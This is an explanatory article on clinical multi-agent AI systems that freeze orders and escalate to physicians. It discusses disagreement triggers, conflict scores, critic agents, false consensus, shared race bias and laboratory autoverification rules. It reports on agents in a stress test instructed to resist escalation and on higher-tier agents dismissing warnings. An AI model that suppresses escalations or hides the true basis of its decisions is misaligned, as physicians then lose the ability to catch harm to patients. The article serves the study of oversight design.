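# Stopping clinical AI workflows and handing control to a physician when agents disagree or risk is too high

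## What does it mean for a clinical AI workflow to stop and call a physician?

Clinical decision support is software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients. The oldest systems apply rules written by experts, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders a drug that reacts with one the patient already takes. Later systems use statistical models to turn scans, notes and laboratory values into a prediction or a risk score. Both kinds produce one output, and a person decides what to do next. Newer systems, most of them built on language models, can carry out several steps of a task, such as looking up records, running calculations and, in some designs, placing orders. Many divide the work among several components, which developers call agents.

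A clinical AI workflow needs a way to stop when its agents contradict each other or when a laboratory value makes the next step dangerous. When it stops, the system withholds its next action and passes the decision to a physician. How much this protects the patient depends first on what the system was about to do.

An agent does one part of a clinical task and may use tools such as a dose calculator, a guideline database or the electronic health record. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes four functions that recur in these designs: planning (splitting a goal into steps), action, reflection (checking results and flagging gaps) and memory of the patient over time. For example, an agent told to optimise a patient's anticoagulation, the treatment that keeps blood from clotting, would retrieve the guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug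 interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. This work used to need several separate systems or a person going between them. The article is a viewpoint, and Dinc and Ardic say that their clinical cases are illustrations, not systems in use.

A multi-agent pipeline is a chain of agents coordinated by an orchestrator, which assigns tasks, collects the outputs and decides the next step. The orchestrator may be another language model or an ordinary program with fixed rules. Because it receives every agent's output, it is the natural place to test whether the workflow should halt. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation has to cover the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and people rather than a single model. A workflow can be bad even if every agent in it is accurate. Dinc and Ardic give the example of an agent that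 reaches the right diagnosis and then fails to order the confirming test or tell the clinician.

### Advising and acting

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, puts the main safety boundary between suggesting an action and carrying it out. In the first case, a clinician reads the output and decides what to do. In the second, the software sends a message to the patient's portal, submits an authorisation request or updates a medication list, while a human nominally supervises but does not approve each step.

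For a prescription, the boundary lies between drafting the order and placing it, which sends it to the pharmacy to be dispensed. At UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, AI may recommend treatment and prebuild orders, but a clinician must click "accept". Richard Zane, its chief medical and innovation officer, attributes that limit in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do. Because a single click places a prebuilt order, the safeguard depends on how carefully the clinician reads the order first. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can weaken the safeguard even if no one changes a setting.

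Stopping a system that only advises means withholding a recommendation or marking a draft as disputed, whereas stopping one that acts means preventing an action, such as giving a patient a drug.

### One patient, from conflict to release

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has a urinary infection and reduced kidney function, and she takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. An infection agent proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic combination. A medication agent objects for two reasons. Sulfamethoxazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so her usual dose becomes too strong and she may bleed. Trimethoprim makes the kidneys retain potassium, which hers already clear poorly, and too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm. A triage agent, which ranks cases by urgency, rates her case as routine.

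Each of these outputs may be defensible on its own. The bacteria may well respond to the drug, the interaction is real, and she may look well this afternoon. But an untreated urinary infection can spread to the kidneys and blood. Both acting and waiting can harm her, so halting the software is not automatically the safe choice.

After the three agents report to the orchestrator, it checks a trigger, the condition that starts a stop. For this patient, the trigger might be any warning from the medication agent about serious bleeding, which would halt a new prescription. It could also be a score for conflict among the agents that rises above a set threshold. When the trigger fires, the system enters a freeze, and the antibiotic order cannot go to the pharmacy until an authorised person releases it. Steps the freeze doesn't cover, such as a urine culture, can go ahead in the meantime.

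The system then escalates the case by calling a physician, and it must hand over both the case information and the right to decide. If the order goes through regardless of the physician's decision, the system has only sent a notification. If the physician can't see the patient's kidney function or latest INR (international normalized ratio, the blood test that shows how strongly warfarin is working), they have the authority to decide but lack information they need to do so.

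The last step is the release, the physician's recorded decision. The physician may let the order proceed unchanged, choose another antibiotic, keep this one and add early tests of clotting and potassium, or cancel the order and examine the patient first. Dinc and Ardic want the record to show which actions the agents began, which ones clinicians approved, and why anyone departed from a recommendation. Their illustrative warfarin agent follows a similar pattern. It tracks INR values, sends an immediate notice for critical ones, schedules borderline ones for review, and cannot adjust a dose without human consent.

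### False stops and missed stops

A false stop occurs when the system freezes even though the automated action was acceptable. Suppose the infection agent had proposed an antibiotic that suits her kidneys and barely affects warfarin, but the medication agent objected because her record still listed an allergy that her doctors had ruled out years ago. The system would then hold up a good prescription on a Friday evening, and the infection would go untreated overnight.

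A missed stop is an automated action that went ahead when a clinician should have intervened. In her case, the orchestrator might treat the "routine" rating as permission, or let two agents outvote the third, and send trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to the pharmacy with no follow-up test. This would be a missed stop even if she never bled, because the definition depends only on whether a clinician should have intervened.

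These two terms don't account for delay. If the system halts correctly at six in the evening and nobody answers until noon the next day, it has made neither error, but the patient has still gone without treatment. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists both delayed and missed escalations among the things a hospital should track when software talks to patients directly. The same measure would make sense for prescriptions.

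A hospital cannot reliably measure its rate of false stops by counting the cases that physicians release unchanged. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a reviewer who changes little may have found accurate work or may not have looked hard. They cite a study of generative models that extracted hospital quality measures, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the models and the human abstractors. The share could be quite different for drug orders. Even so, a hospital that wants to know its rate of false stops will need someone to judge the disputed cases independently of the physician who released them.

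### Three forms of human oversight

A hospital can require approval of every action, as Yale New Haven Health does for clinical work. Its chief digital health officer, Lee Schwamm, says in *Kill switches, guardrails* that all its tools for clinical decisions and diagnosis need a human in the loop. The 71-year-old's antibiotic would then wait for a clinician whether or not the agents agreed, and a stop would signal that this draft deserves more attention than the forty before it.

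The second form is escalation of selected cases. The system places the orders that pass its checks and calls a physician for the others. The share of cases it handles alone is its coverage. This form depends almost entirely on the trigger, because no clinician reviews a case before the order is placed unless the trigger goes off.

In supervision after the fact, the system acts first and a clinician later reviews all or a sample of its actions. Yale New Haven allows something close to this in administration, where models that exceed its benchmarks may run on their own with periodic audits. Whether this would be adequate for this patient depends mostly on how soon the review happens. A review the next morning would come after a dose or two, when switching drugs can still prevent most of the harm, but a monthly audit would find the harm only after it had happened.

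Poursoltan and colleagues use other labels for these arrangements. In their terms, human-in-the-loop means that a person reviews each output before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop means that software acts without prior review while staff oversee it asynchronously. This label covers both escalation and later supervision, since preset criteria may send some cases to a person and staff may check some actions shortly after they occur. Even a system that they call automated has escalation pathways, and people resolve the cases that come through them. In silent deployment, the software runs on real cases and logs outputs that nobody sees or acts on. A hospital could use such a period to count how often a trigger would fire before any patient depends on it.

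Opinions differ on whether these arrangements are steps toward greater autonomy. Zane expects agents to start in a shadow-like mode and earn autonomy once they prove accurate, and Dinc and Ardic also expect wider limits after formal validation. Poursoltan and colleagues argue that more automation is not inherently the goal and that human review may remain the right long-term arrangement for many uses. Their caution seems better founded for prescribing. The stop exists for patients such as those with a urinary infection who also take warfarin and have weak kidneys, and an agent can build an excellent record on ordinary urinary infections while meeting very few of them.

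### How far agents act in clinical care in late 2026

Early in 2026, health-system executives told Becker's Hospital Review that most of their agents were administrative. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, an agent had sorted more than 150,000 IT incidents in five months, and others cancelled and rescheduled appointments. Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona used agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but was not yet extending them beyond those departments. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said that high-stakes clinical workflows were "still in the first inning". In the autumn, most agents still seem to be administrative, though the line between administrative and clinical work has become less clear.

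Surveys appear to show a steep rise in healthcare organisations' use of agentic AI. In December 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) reported that the research firm KLAS had interviewed more than 3,000 people, of whom 17 mentioned agentic AI, and had found one organisation using it. Microsoft and the Health Management Academy then found that 43% of respondents were piloting or testing it and 3% had agents in live workflows (Becker's Hospital Review, *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI*). In October, *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that 28% of organisations had agentic AI in production and another 44% were piloting or testing new uses.

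Those figures don't form a reliable trend because the surveys reached different people. The October figures come from Imprivata's survey of 250 security and AI strategy officials, and Imprivata is a digital security company with an interest in the answer. The survey's 28% figure also doesn't distinguish agents that book appointments from agents involved in treatment. In the same survey, 72% of health industry leaders said that AI tools or agents go into use without formal IT approval, so an official inventory may well undercount them. Use has probably grown, but these numbers don't show how much of the growth is clinical.

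Later reports describe both growing use of AI and continued limits on it. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, wrote in October that clinical use of agents was increasing, including in documentation, diagnostics and patient monitoring. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) similarly describes AI systems being used in billing, scheduling and, increasingly, decisions about patients. Yet Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*, found that technology leaders still refuse some uses. In November, Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage*, described a Google Cloud report in which nearly 60% of surveyed executives said they had faced integration and deployment challenges. HealthLeaders (2026) reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practice, but this figure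 covers AI of any kind, so it doesn't measure the use of agents that act.

A Utah program lets AI models refill medications, and the federal government is working on a regulatory pathway for independent AI physicians, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians react to White House AI push*. In most American hospitals, though, the 71-year-old's antibiotic order would probably still be a draft waiting for approval, and the physician would see a stop as a flag on that draft.

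Hospitals are also preparing to shut off AI tools entirely. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that health IT leaders say they now design a tool's kill switch before launch. UCHealth combines its kill switch with audit logs and a ban on access to ordering. A kill switch turns off the whole tool, but this patient needs a stop that holds back one order while the rest of her care continues. A hospital can have a kill switch and still have no way to hold a single order.

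## When do AI agents count as disagreeing, and what does their agreement prove?

A system that can hold a single order also needs a rule for when to hold it. If disagreement among agents is the trigger, the rule has to define disagreement precisely enough for the orchestrator to check for it. When the system finds no conflict, the agents' agreement replaces a physician's review, so it deserves as much scrutiny as their disagreement.

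### What agents can disagree about

Two agents may differ only in wording, as when one writes "cystitis" and the other writes "lower urinary tract infection", which a clinician would read as the same finding. They may differ on the diagnosis. For the 71-year-old woman on warfarin, one agent might conclude that the infection is confined to the bladder and another that it has reached a kidney. They may differ on the action, as her agents do when one proposes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and another objects. Or they may differ on urgency, which in her case is whether treatment has to start tonight.

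Conflict over the action matters most because the action reaches the patient. Her infection agent and medication agent agree that she has a urinary infection, so a trigger that compared only diagnoses would detect no conflict and let the order go to the pharmacy. If two agents instead named different diagnoses but proposed the same suitable antibiotic and the same urine culture, holding the prescription would delay her treatment without changing it. The clinician should still hear about the dispute, because it might affect how long she takes the drug and how soon someone checks on her, but it is a weak reason to hold back the first dose.

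Urgency is harder to compare because the triage agent's "routine" rating concerns the patient's condition now, while the medication agent's warning concerns the days ahead. An orchestrator that averaged them would be combining answers to different questions. It would do better to ask every agent whether this patient should receive this drug, at this dose, now.

Agents can also give the same answer for conflicting reasons. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, describe three specialist agents that all chose the same option while relying on incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The agent that combined their answers treated the difference as one of terminology. A trigger that can't distinguish differences in wording from real conflicts will stop some workflows unnecessarily and miss others that should stop.

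### Measuring conflict from text

One way to detect disagreement is to compare what the agents write. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a system called HetMedAgent. In its main test, one specialist model read heart ultrasound reports and another read ECG images. GPT-4o, a general language model since replaced by newer ones, combined their findings to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, why, and how severe the episode would be.

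HetMedAgent turns each finding into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text as a direction in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match. It is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For two agents whose findings have similarity s, the conflict score is:

conflict = 1 − (1 + s)/2

A similarity of 0.2 gives 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. With more than two agents, each agent's score is its average conflict with all the others.

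Unrelated findings have a similarity of 0 and so a conflict score of 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 in the example. This is a problem for a trigger because specialists are supposed to report on different things. Her infection agent writes about bacteria and her medication agent about clotting, and the two texts might score near 0.5 whether or not the agents opposed the same order. The score could also miss a real conflict. "Start the antibiotic tonight" and "do not start the antibiotic tonight" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. Wang and colleagues show that their score handles two constructed examples, which is thin support for a rule that decides when to call a physician. One example uses different terms for the same finding, and the other uses overlapping words with contradictory meanings.

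The conflict score has a second use in HetMedAgent, which is to tell the general model how much weight to give each specialist. The system multiplies a specialist's confidence, c, by 1 minus its conflict score, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. With two specialists, each has only the other to disagree with, so both have the same conflict score, d. The first specialist's weight is then:

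c₁(1 − d) / [c₁(1 − d) + c₂(1 − d)] = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

With two specialists, the conflict term cancels out of the weights. If their confidences are 0.9 and 0.6, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, whether the specialists agree completely or contradict each other. Weighting the findings improved predictions by about two percentage points over treating them equally, but all 613 cases in the main test had exactly two specialists, so the whole gain must have come from the confidence values. Confidence here means the probability the model assigned to its own words, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge isn't the same as clinical correctness.

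With three agents, conflict does change the weights, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose two findings have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the third. The conflict scores are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, and if all three agents are equally confident, the weights are roughly 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29. The formula gives less weight to the agent whose finding differs most from the others. For the 71-year-old, that could be the medication agent, the only one that accounted for her warfarin. Wang and colleagues leave tests with more than two specialists to future work.

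Conflict also makes up a third of the uncertainty score that HetMedAgent compares with a threshold before it calls a clinician, and it seems to help there. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, and divided F1 on the cases the system kept by F1 on the cases it escalated. A higher ratio means the system escalated the harder cases. Removing conflict from the uncertainty score lowered the ratio from 1.679 to 1.460, so differences between texts carry some information about how difficult a case is. HetMedAgent's tasks were all predictions, so it is unknown whether these differences would reveal that two agents disagree about a prescription.

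### Checking an answer, or raising a flag

An orchestrator can avoid comparing texts if one agent judges another's conclusion directly. In Iyer, Bhathawala and colleagues (2026), in *FRAC-MAS*, four vision models together classify an X-ray as healthy or as one of seven types of fracture. A critic agent makes its own diagnosis before it sees theirs, and then replies "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The case goes to a human under any of three conditions:

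- The critic rejects the diagnosis.
- The critic prefers a different diagnosis with confidence above 0.6.
- The conformal prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, holds more than one class.

An "uncertain" reply isn't on the list, so a critic that leans towards another fracture type with a confidence of 0.5 wouldn't stop the workflow unless the prediction set also contained several classes.

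On 112 test images, the system escalated 15 (13.4%) and was right on 93.8% of the rest, compared with 91.1% overall. Of the 15 escalated images, four had a wrong diagnosis and 11 had a correct one. The system confirmed six wrong diagnoses among the other 97, so it missed more errors than it caught. It still did better than chance, because escalating 15 images at random would have caught only one or two errors. Iyer and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of 89.3% in one place, which would mean the system caught six of twelve errors. They emphasise a 7.5-fold reduction in escalations, but the comparison is with a single agent that escalated every image.

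The paper doesn't report which condition caused each escalation. The prediction sets held 1.08 classes on average, so if none was empty, at most nine of the 112 images had more than one class. In that case, the critic alone must have prompted at least six of the 15 escalations.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) arranges language-model agents in three tiers modelled on hospital ranks such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent returns a risk level, a confidence value, its reasoning and a yes-or-no recommendation to escalate. A case becomes eligible to move up if any agent in the tier recommends escalation, or if the tier's joint discussion ends in that recommendation. The agents in the next tier can accept the case or send it back with comments.

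A higher-tier agent that refuses an escalation might correctly recognize that an allergy warning is out of date and prevent an unnecessary stop. It might also dismiss the warfarin warning, and no physician would see it. In a stress test, Kim and colleagues added agents instructed to rate risks as low and resist escalation. Safety scores fell as the number of these agents grew, though they stayed above those of two other multi-agent systems. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, which suggests that physicians can supply something the agents lack. A hospital that wants serious medication warnings to reach a physician shouldn't let another model block them.

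Kim and colleagues also found that the system's requests for a clinician often came when agents were highly confident. When confidence was above 90% for these requests, the system had usually rated the case as high or critical risk. A trigger based only on doubt or disagreement would miss these cases.

### The cost of letting any agent stop the work

If any agent can stop an order, each agent's false alarms add to the others'. Suppose five agents each raise a false alarm on 5% of safe orders, independently of one another. The chance that none raises one on a given safe order is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the system freezes 22.6% of safe orders. A hospital with 1,000 safe prescriptions a week would have about 226 needless freezes. The percentage is lower if the agents tend to raise false alarms on the same orders, and it falls to 5% if they always do.

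Requiring two flags removes most of these freezes, but it also removes the protection this patient needs. The table illustrates this with invented rates. Each agent has a 5% false alarm rate. In the third column, every agent has a 60% chance of noticing the danger. In the last column, only the medication agent can notice it, with a 90% chance, and the other four flag only at their 5% false alarm rate.

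| Who can freeze the order | Safe orders frozen | Dangers stopped if all agents can notice them | Dangers stopped if only the medication agent can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five agents | 22.6% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| At least two of five agents | 2.3% | 91.3% | 16.8% |
| The medication agent alone | 5.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |

An interaction with warfarin belongs in the last column. A rule requiring two flags would stop about one in six of these orders, mostly because another agent happened to raise a false alarm at the same time. Giving each specialist agent its own field of responsibility looks more promising than counting votes. The medication agent could freeze an order on its own if it found a serious interaction, while an agent with a vague worry outside its own field would need a second flag. Fixed rules for named dangers can cover some of the remaining cases without relying on any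 agent's judgement.

### What unanimous agreement is worth

Suppose three agents each make the wrong choice in 10% of yes-or-no decisions. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) and all three will be right in 72.9%. Unanimous agreement would then be excellent evidence that the choice is right, because only about one unanimous decision in 700 would be wrong.

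Now suppose that 30% of each agent's errors have a common cause that misleads all three at once. These shared errors occur in 3% of cases. The agents' separate errors rarely coincide and add almost nothing, so all three are wrong in about 3% of cases, roughly 30 times as often as when their errors were independent. Nearly 4% of unanimous decisions are wrong. That is lower than a single agent's 10% error rate, but much higher than the one in 700 for independent errors.

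Shared errors also make disagreement a less reliable trigger for escalation. If the agents err independently, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. The third agent dissents in 96% of those, so a rule that escalates any disagreement catches them. With the shared errors, the same rule catches only about a third of the majority's errors, because in the rest all three agents agree and the order goes through.

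Agents can make the same mistake because they rely on the same incomplete record. If another clinic prescribed this patient's warfarin and her hospital record doesn't list it, three agents built on three different models may all approve the antibiotic. A shared mistake can also start within the system, when an early agent misreads something and the later agents work from its summary.

### How agents reach a false consensus

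Zhu and colleagues studied how errors spread in this way. They ran six multi-agent systems on six sets of medical questions, three text-only and three with images, under four language-model settings for each type, for a total of 144 combinations and 14,400 cases. They had first collected 3,600 logs of agents working and used 720 of them to define ten kinds of failure. Two clinical experts then applied the definitions to 360 other logs and agreed well (kappa of 0.76, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

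An AI auditor looked for these failures while the systems worked, without altering what they did. Medical experts checked 400 of its judgements. They rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had flagged and found six failures among the 200 judgements in which it had flagged none. The auditor's failure rates are therefore approximate, and the high ones are probably too high.

Even with a generous correction, discussion among the agents looks very different from a second opinion. In 98.42% of cases, agents repeated their initial views at least once instead of going back to the evidence. In 16.63%, they introduced a fact or visual finding that the source didn't support. In one case, an agent first chose the right answer about a pathology image but misread a specimen label as a surgical clamp. The other agents relied on this error, and the team unanimously agreed on a wrong answer.

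Giving the agents different job titles didn't reliably make them think differently. In 42.73% of cases, an agent didn't reason in line with its assigned specialty. For a microscope slide of cervical tissue, one system recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. The titles still influenced the result. In 28.76% of cases, the agent that combined the answers relied on a speaker's role without checking the evidence. For example, when two specialists held to one reading of a pelvic CT scan, it adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology".

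The most worrying failure for a stop triggered by disagreement is the loss of a correct minority view, which happened in 5.11% of all cases. Many cases never contain a correct minority view, so the risk of losing one when it does appear must be higher. In one example, an agent noticed enlarged ventricles on a scan, but the final answer followed two other agents that had called them normal. The rate of loss was 3.75% when the agents' views were first combined and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Longer discussion may explain some of that rise, but the cases that reach a third round are probably also the hardest.

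Discussion improved the systems' accuracy unevenly, and many scored lower than a single strong model. The tests used benchmark questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that consult a live patient record or call a drug-interaction tool. Those agents have more chances both to correct a false premise and to adopt one. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat even a unanimous recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis. That advice seems sound because the agents seldom rechecked the evidence.

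### A bias that every agent shares

An error that all the agents share from the start is even harder to detect. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), a different group from the one behind HetMedAgent, tested this in *Disparity Laundering* with 120 real emergency cases. They changed only the patient's stated race and compared the urgency that the agents assigned on the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Each team had five copies of one model, which first answered alone and then debated for two rounds before a final step combined their answers. They tested five model families and four communication patterns: every agent reads all the others, each reads two neighbours, each reads only the one before it, or all exchange goes through a central agent.

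When the patient's race label changed from White to Black, agents working alone changed their urgency rating by at least one level in 6.2% to 10.6% of readings. In every model family, the Black version of the patient received the more urgent rating more often than the White version, with counts ranging from 63 versus 26 for Phi-4 to 99 versus 11 for Llama.

None of the 20 combinations of model and communication pattern removed this difference. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams' average decision gave the Black version more urgent care, and the other three runs showed no difference. The researchers report that debate left the difference as large as before or larger in 13 of the 20 combinations and reduced it in seven. The differences are small, at most 0.069 of a level on average, and the researchers present them as descriptive estimates. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger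 evidence than the size of any one of them.

In one case, three of the five agents initially rated the Black version of a patient one level more urgent than the White version, and the other two rated both versions the same. After one round of debate, those two had adopted the majority's rating, and every later stage was unanimous. A trigger that checks for conflict would therefore have detected the split only if it ran before the debate.

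A physician who read the agents' explanations wouldn't have found the cause either. In a further test with written reasons, the two versions of a patient received different urgency in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. Telling the final step to be fair, or removing every mention of race from what it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the bias was already in the agents' numbers. The difference can be found only by running the whole system on both versions of the same patient and comparing the decisions, which a check on agreement doesn't do.

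### Does debate remove useful dissent?

Debate can erase a correct objection, as the enlarged ventricles and the emergency case show, but it can also correct mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Mistral's average error against the recorded triage level fell from 1.04 levels for a single agent to between 0.92 and 0.97 for a team. The other four models improved slightly or not at all. Teams therefore removed some of Mistral's scattered errors, but the bias its agents shared remained.

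Kim and colleagues compared debate with simpler methods on several safety tests, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Debate produced appropriate answers to 60.6% of deliberately difficult medical prompts, against 48.5% for the model alone. It did worse than the model alone on multiple-choice questions about physical and mental health (86.0% against 90.8%) and slightly better on a test of ethical choices in medical triage (55.5% against 53.2%). Debate scored above simple majority voting on all three tests, though by less than one point on the health questions. The benefit seems to depend on the task, and agents did not have to approve a real prescription in any of these tests.

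How an agent responds to an objection probably matters more than the number of rounds. Zhu and colleagues describe a useful review in which an agent went back to the evidence and pointed out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two cases of a breathing tube entering the gullet. If the infection agent answered the warfarin warning by finding that the patient had stopped taking warfarin last month, the conflict would be resolved for a good reason, but if the medication agent gave way only because two others disagreed with it, the danger to the patient would be unchanged.

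An orchestrator can protect against this by recording each agent's answer before the agent reads any other, and by applying the trigger to those first answers. The agents can still debate afterwards, but the debate should cancel a stop only when someone can point to a new fact in the patient's record. If the disputed action could cause serious harm, a physician should make that judgement. This causes more false stops, because some early objections are mistaken.

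### Do varied agents make fewer errors together?

Agents with different knowledge can do better than one general model or a group of language models playing different medical roles. Wang and colleagues tested HetMedAgent using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who didn't, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-4o alone averaged 0.671 over the three tasks. Adding specialists trained on thousands of heart tests raised the average to 0.752 with ultrasound only, 0.734 with ECG only, and 0.798 with both. MedAgents, which uses role-playing, averaged about 0.755 on the same tasks.

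This is good evidence for varied expertise, but the cases came mainly from one institution, and the result concerns the accuracy of the combined prediction. It doesn't show how often the specialists were wrong together. A hospital would need to know that before treating their agreement as a reason to skip a physician.

FRAC-MAS comes closer to answering that, because its critic and its vision models are different kinds of system. The error rate was 8.9% originally and 6.2% among the cases that passed all the checks, so agreement lowered the risk of error by about a third. There were only six errors among the confirmed cases, so one or two more would change the result considerably, but the reduction is far smaller than it would be if the systems' errors were independent.

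Some designers choose a critic from a different model family so that it won't repeat the first model's mistakes. *TriAgent* (2026), a system for emergency triage, uses GPT-5-nano to coordinate the work and a Qwen model to check whether the proposed drugs and actions are medically plausible. Among the 395 cases with detailed logs, the critique step sent 38.2% back for correction. Of the corrected cases, 20% ended with at least one action excluded on safety grounds, compared with 11% of the others. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the Qwen model, because the critique step also includes three checks for completeness and the study has no comparison with a critic from GPT-5-nano's own family.

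Two different language models can also agree because of something they share. TriAgent assigned the same urgency with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as with GPT-5-nano in 92.3% of cases, although each version was right in only about 66%. Both versions must therefore have assigned the same wrong urgency in at least a quarter of all cases. That doesn't prove that the language models make the same errors, because both versions rely on one separate classifier to set the urgency. The agreement is also hard to interpret because three runs with the original model, GPT-5-nano, gave the same urgency in only half of the cases. But the example does show how a team can use two respected models without getting two independent judgments of urgency.

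*Disparity Laundering* provides more direct evidence. Five families of models from different developers all leaned the same way on race before exchanging answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test teams that mix these families, but no member of a mixed team would lean the other way on average. They cite earlier work in which using a variety of models did not by itself stop a team from amplifying bias.

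Changing what the agents saw had a larger effect. When each of the five agents saw a different demographic version of the same patient and read all the other agents' output, the gap between the agents that saw a Black patient and those that saw a White one shrank by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where each agent read only the output of the one before it, the gap persisted or grew. A prescription check could similarly give agents different sources of information. One agent might check the hospital's medication list while another checks the pharmacy's dispensing records, which would show the warfarin missing from the hospital list.

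A hospital can measure how much its agents' errors overlap before it relies on their agreement. It needs past cases with answers that clinicians have settled independently, and the answer each agent gave before any discussion. The cases should include many patients who take warfarin or have poor kidney function. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in about one case in 1,000. If the hospital finds 30 such cases in 1,000, the agents' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent agents would be.

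## Which risks should stop the workflow even when the agents agree?

A hospital also needs to stop some workflows when every agent approves the next step, even if its agents never share a mistake. Suppose the 71-year-old's potassium comes back at 6.8 mmol/L, when the usual upper limit is about 5. Her agents might all propose the correct treatment, but she would still need a physician at once, because potassium that high can stop the heart.

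A risk trigger has to check the patient's record and the proposed action directly, whatever the agents conclude. Clinical laboratories have long used similar checks.

### How laboratories decide which results to hold

Large laboratories produce more results than their staff can comfortably read. Many use autoverification, software that releases a result to the patient's record if it breaks none of the laboratory's rules and otherwise holds it for a person to review.

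Critical values are test results that call for urgent medical attention. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, advise laboratories never to release these automatically. Staff should check them by hand and tell the clinician immediately.

Another rule is the delta check, which compares a new result with the patient's previous one and holds the new result if the change is too large. Nosanchuk and Gottman proposed it in 1974 to find specimens labelled with the wrong patient's name, according to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*. A large change can also mean the patient has become ill, so a person has to work out which explanation is right.

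Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, published the full rule set of a 535-bed university hospital in Turkey. Its delta check uses this limit:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVw²)

CVa is the analyser's variation and CVw is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary. For potassium, the limit is a 14.4% change within 90 days. A rise from 4.2 to 4.9 mmol/L is 16.7%, so the software would hold the result even though both values are normal.

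Some rules combine several tests. If potassium is above 7 mmol/L and calcium is low, the sample may contain EDTA, an additive from another blood tube, and the patient's real potassium may be normal. An agent that started treatment based on that result could harm the patient.

The Turkish laboratory released 71.1% of individual results automatically, but only 21% of tubes passed every check. One broken rule is enough to hold a result, and one tube may be used for many tests. Çinpolat cites a calculation that a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the reference range. An orchestrator that checked 20 values before each prescription would also stop often if its limits were as narrow as those reference ranges.

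Çinpolat couldn't calculate how many holds were unnecessary or how many releases were wrong. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured both. An expert panel reviewed 20,996 reports from 20 Chinese hospitals and decided that 1,808 (8.6%) needed a person's attention. The researchers then ran two sets of rules on the same reports.

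| Rule set | Reports held | Held unnecessarily | Released but needed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 359 rules | 10,602 (50.5%) | 8,997 | 203 |
| Revised, 428 rules | 5,485 (26.1%) | 4,119 | 442 |

The revised set has more rules but holds fewer reports, mainly because its limits come from 113,956 past reports rather than staff's stricter judgement. It also skips the delta check when both results are normal, so a rise in potassium from 4.2 to 4.9 wouldn't trigger it. The revision avoided 4,878 unnecessary reviews but let through 239 more reports that needed review. Only a quarter of the reports it still held needed review.

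That trade-off may be reasonable for laboratory reports, because a clinician usually reads the result before acting on it. It would be harder to defend for an agent that places orders, because a danger it misses may reach the patient before a clinician sees it.

### Sorting the triggers

Laboratory rules mostly concern test results, but the patient's condition, the action itself or a gap in the record can also make a clinical workflow dangerous. The table sorts the triggers by what the orchestrator must check.

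| Type of trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Patient state | Very low blood pressure or new confusion | A decline that nobody has recorded yet |
| Test result | Potassium of 6.8 mmol/L | A dangerous trend below the limit |
| Proposed action | A new drug that interacts with warfarin | A harmful omission, such as no treatment |
| Reversibility | An injection that acts within minutes | A slow harm that nobody is monitoring |
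| Missing data | No recent kidney test | An entry that is present but wrong |

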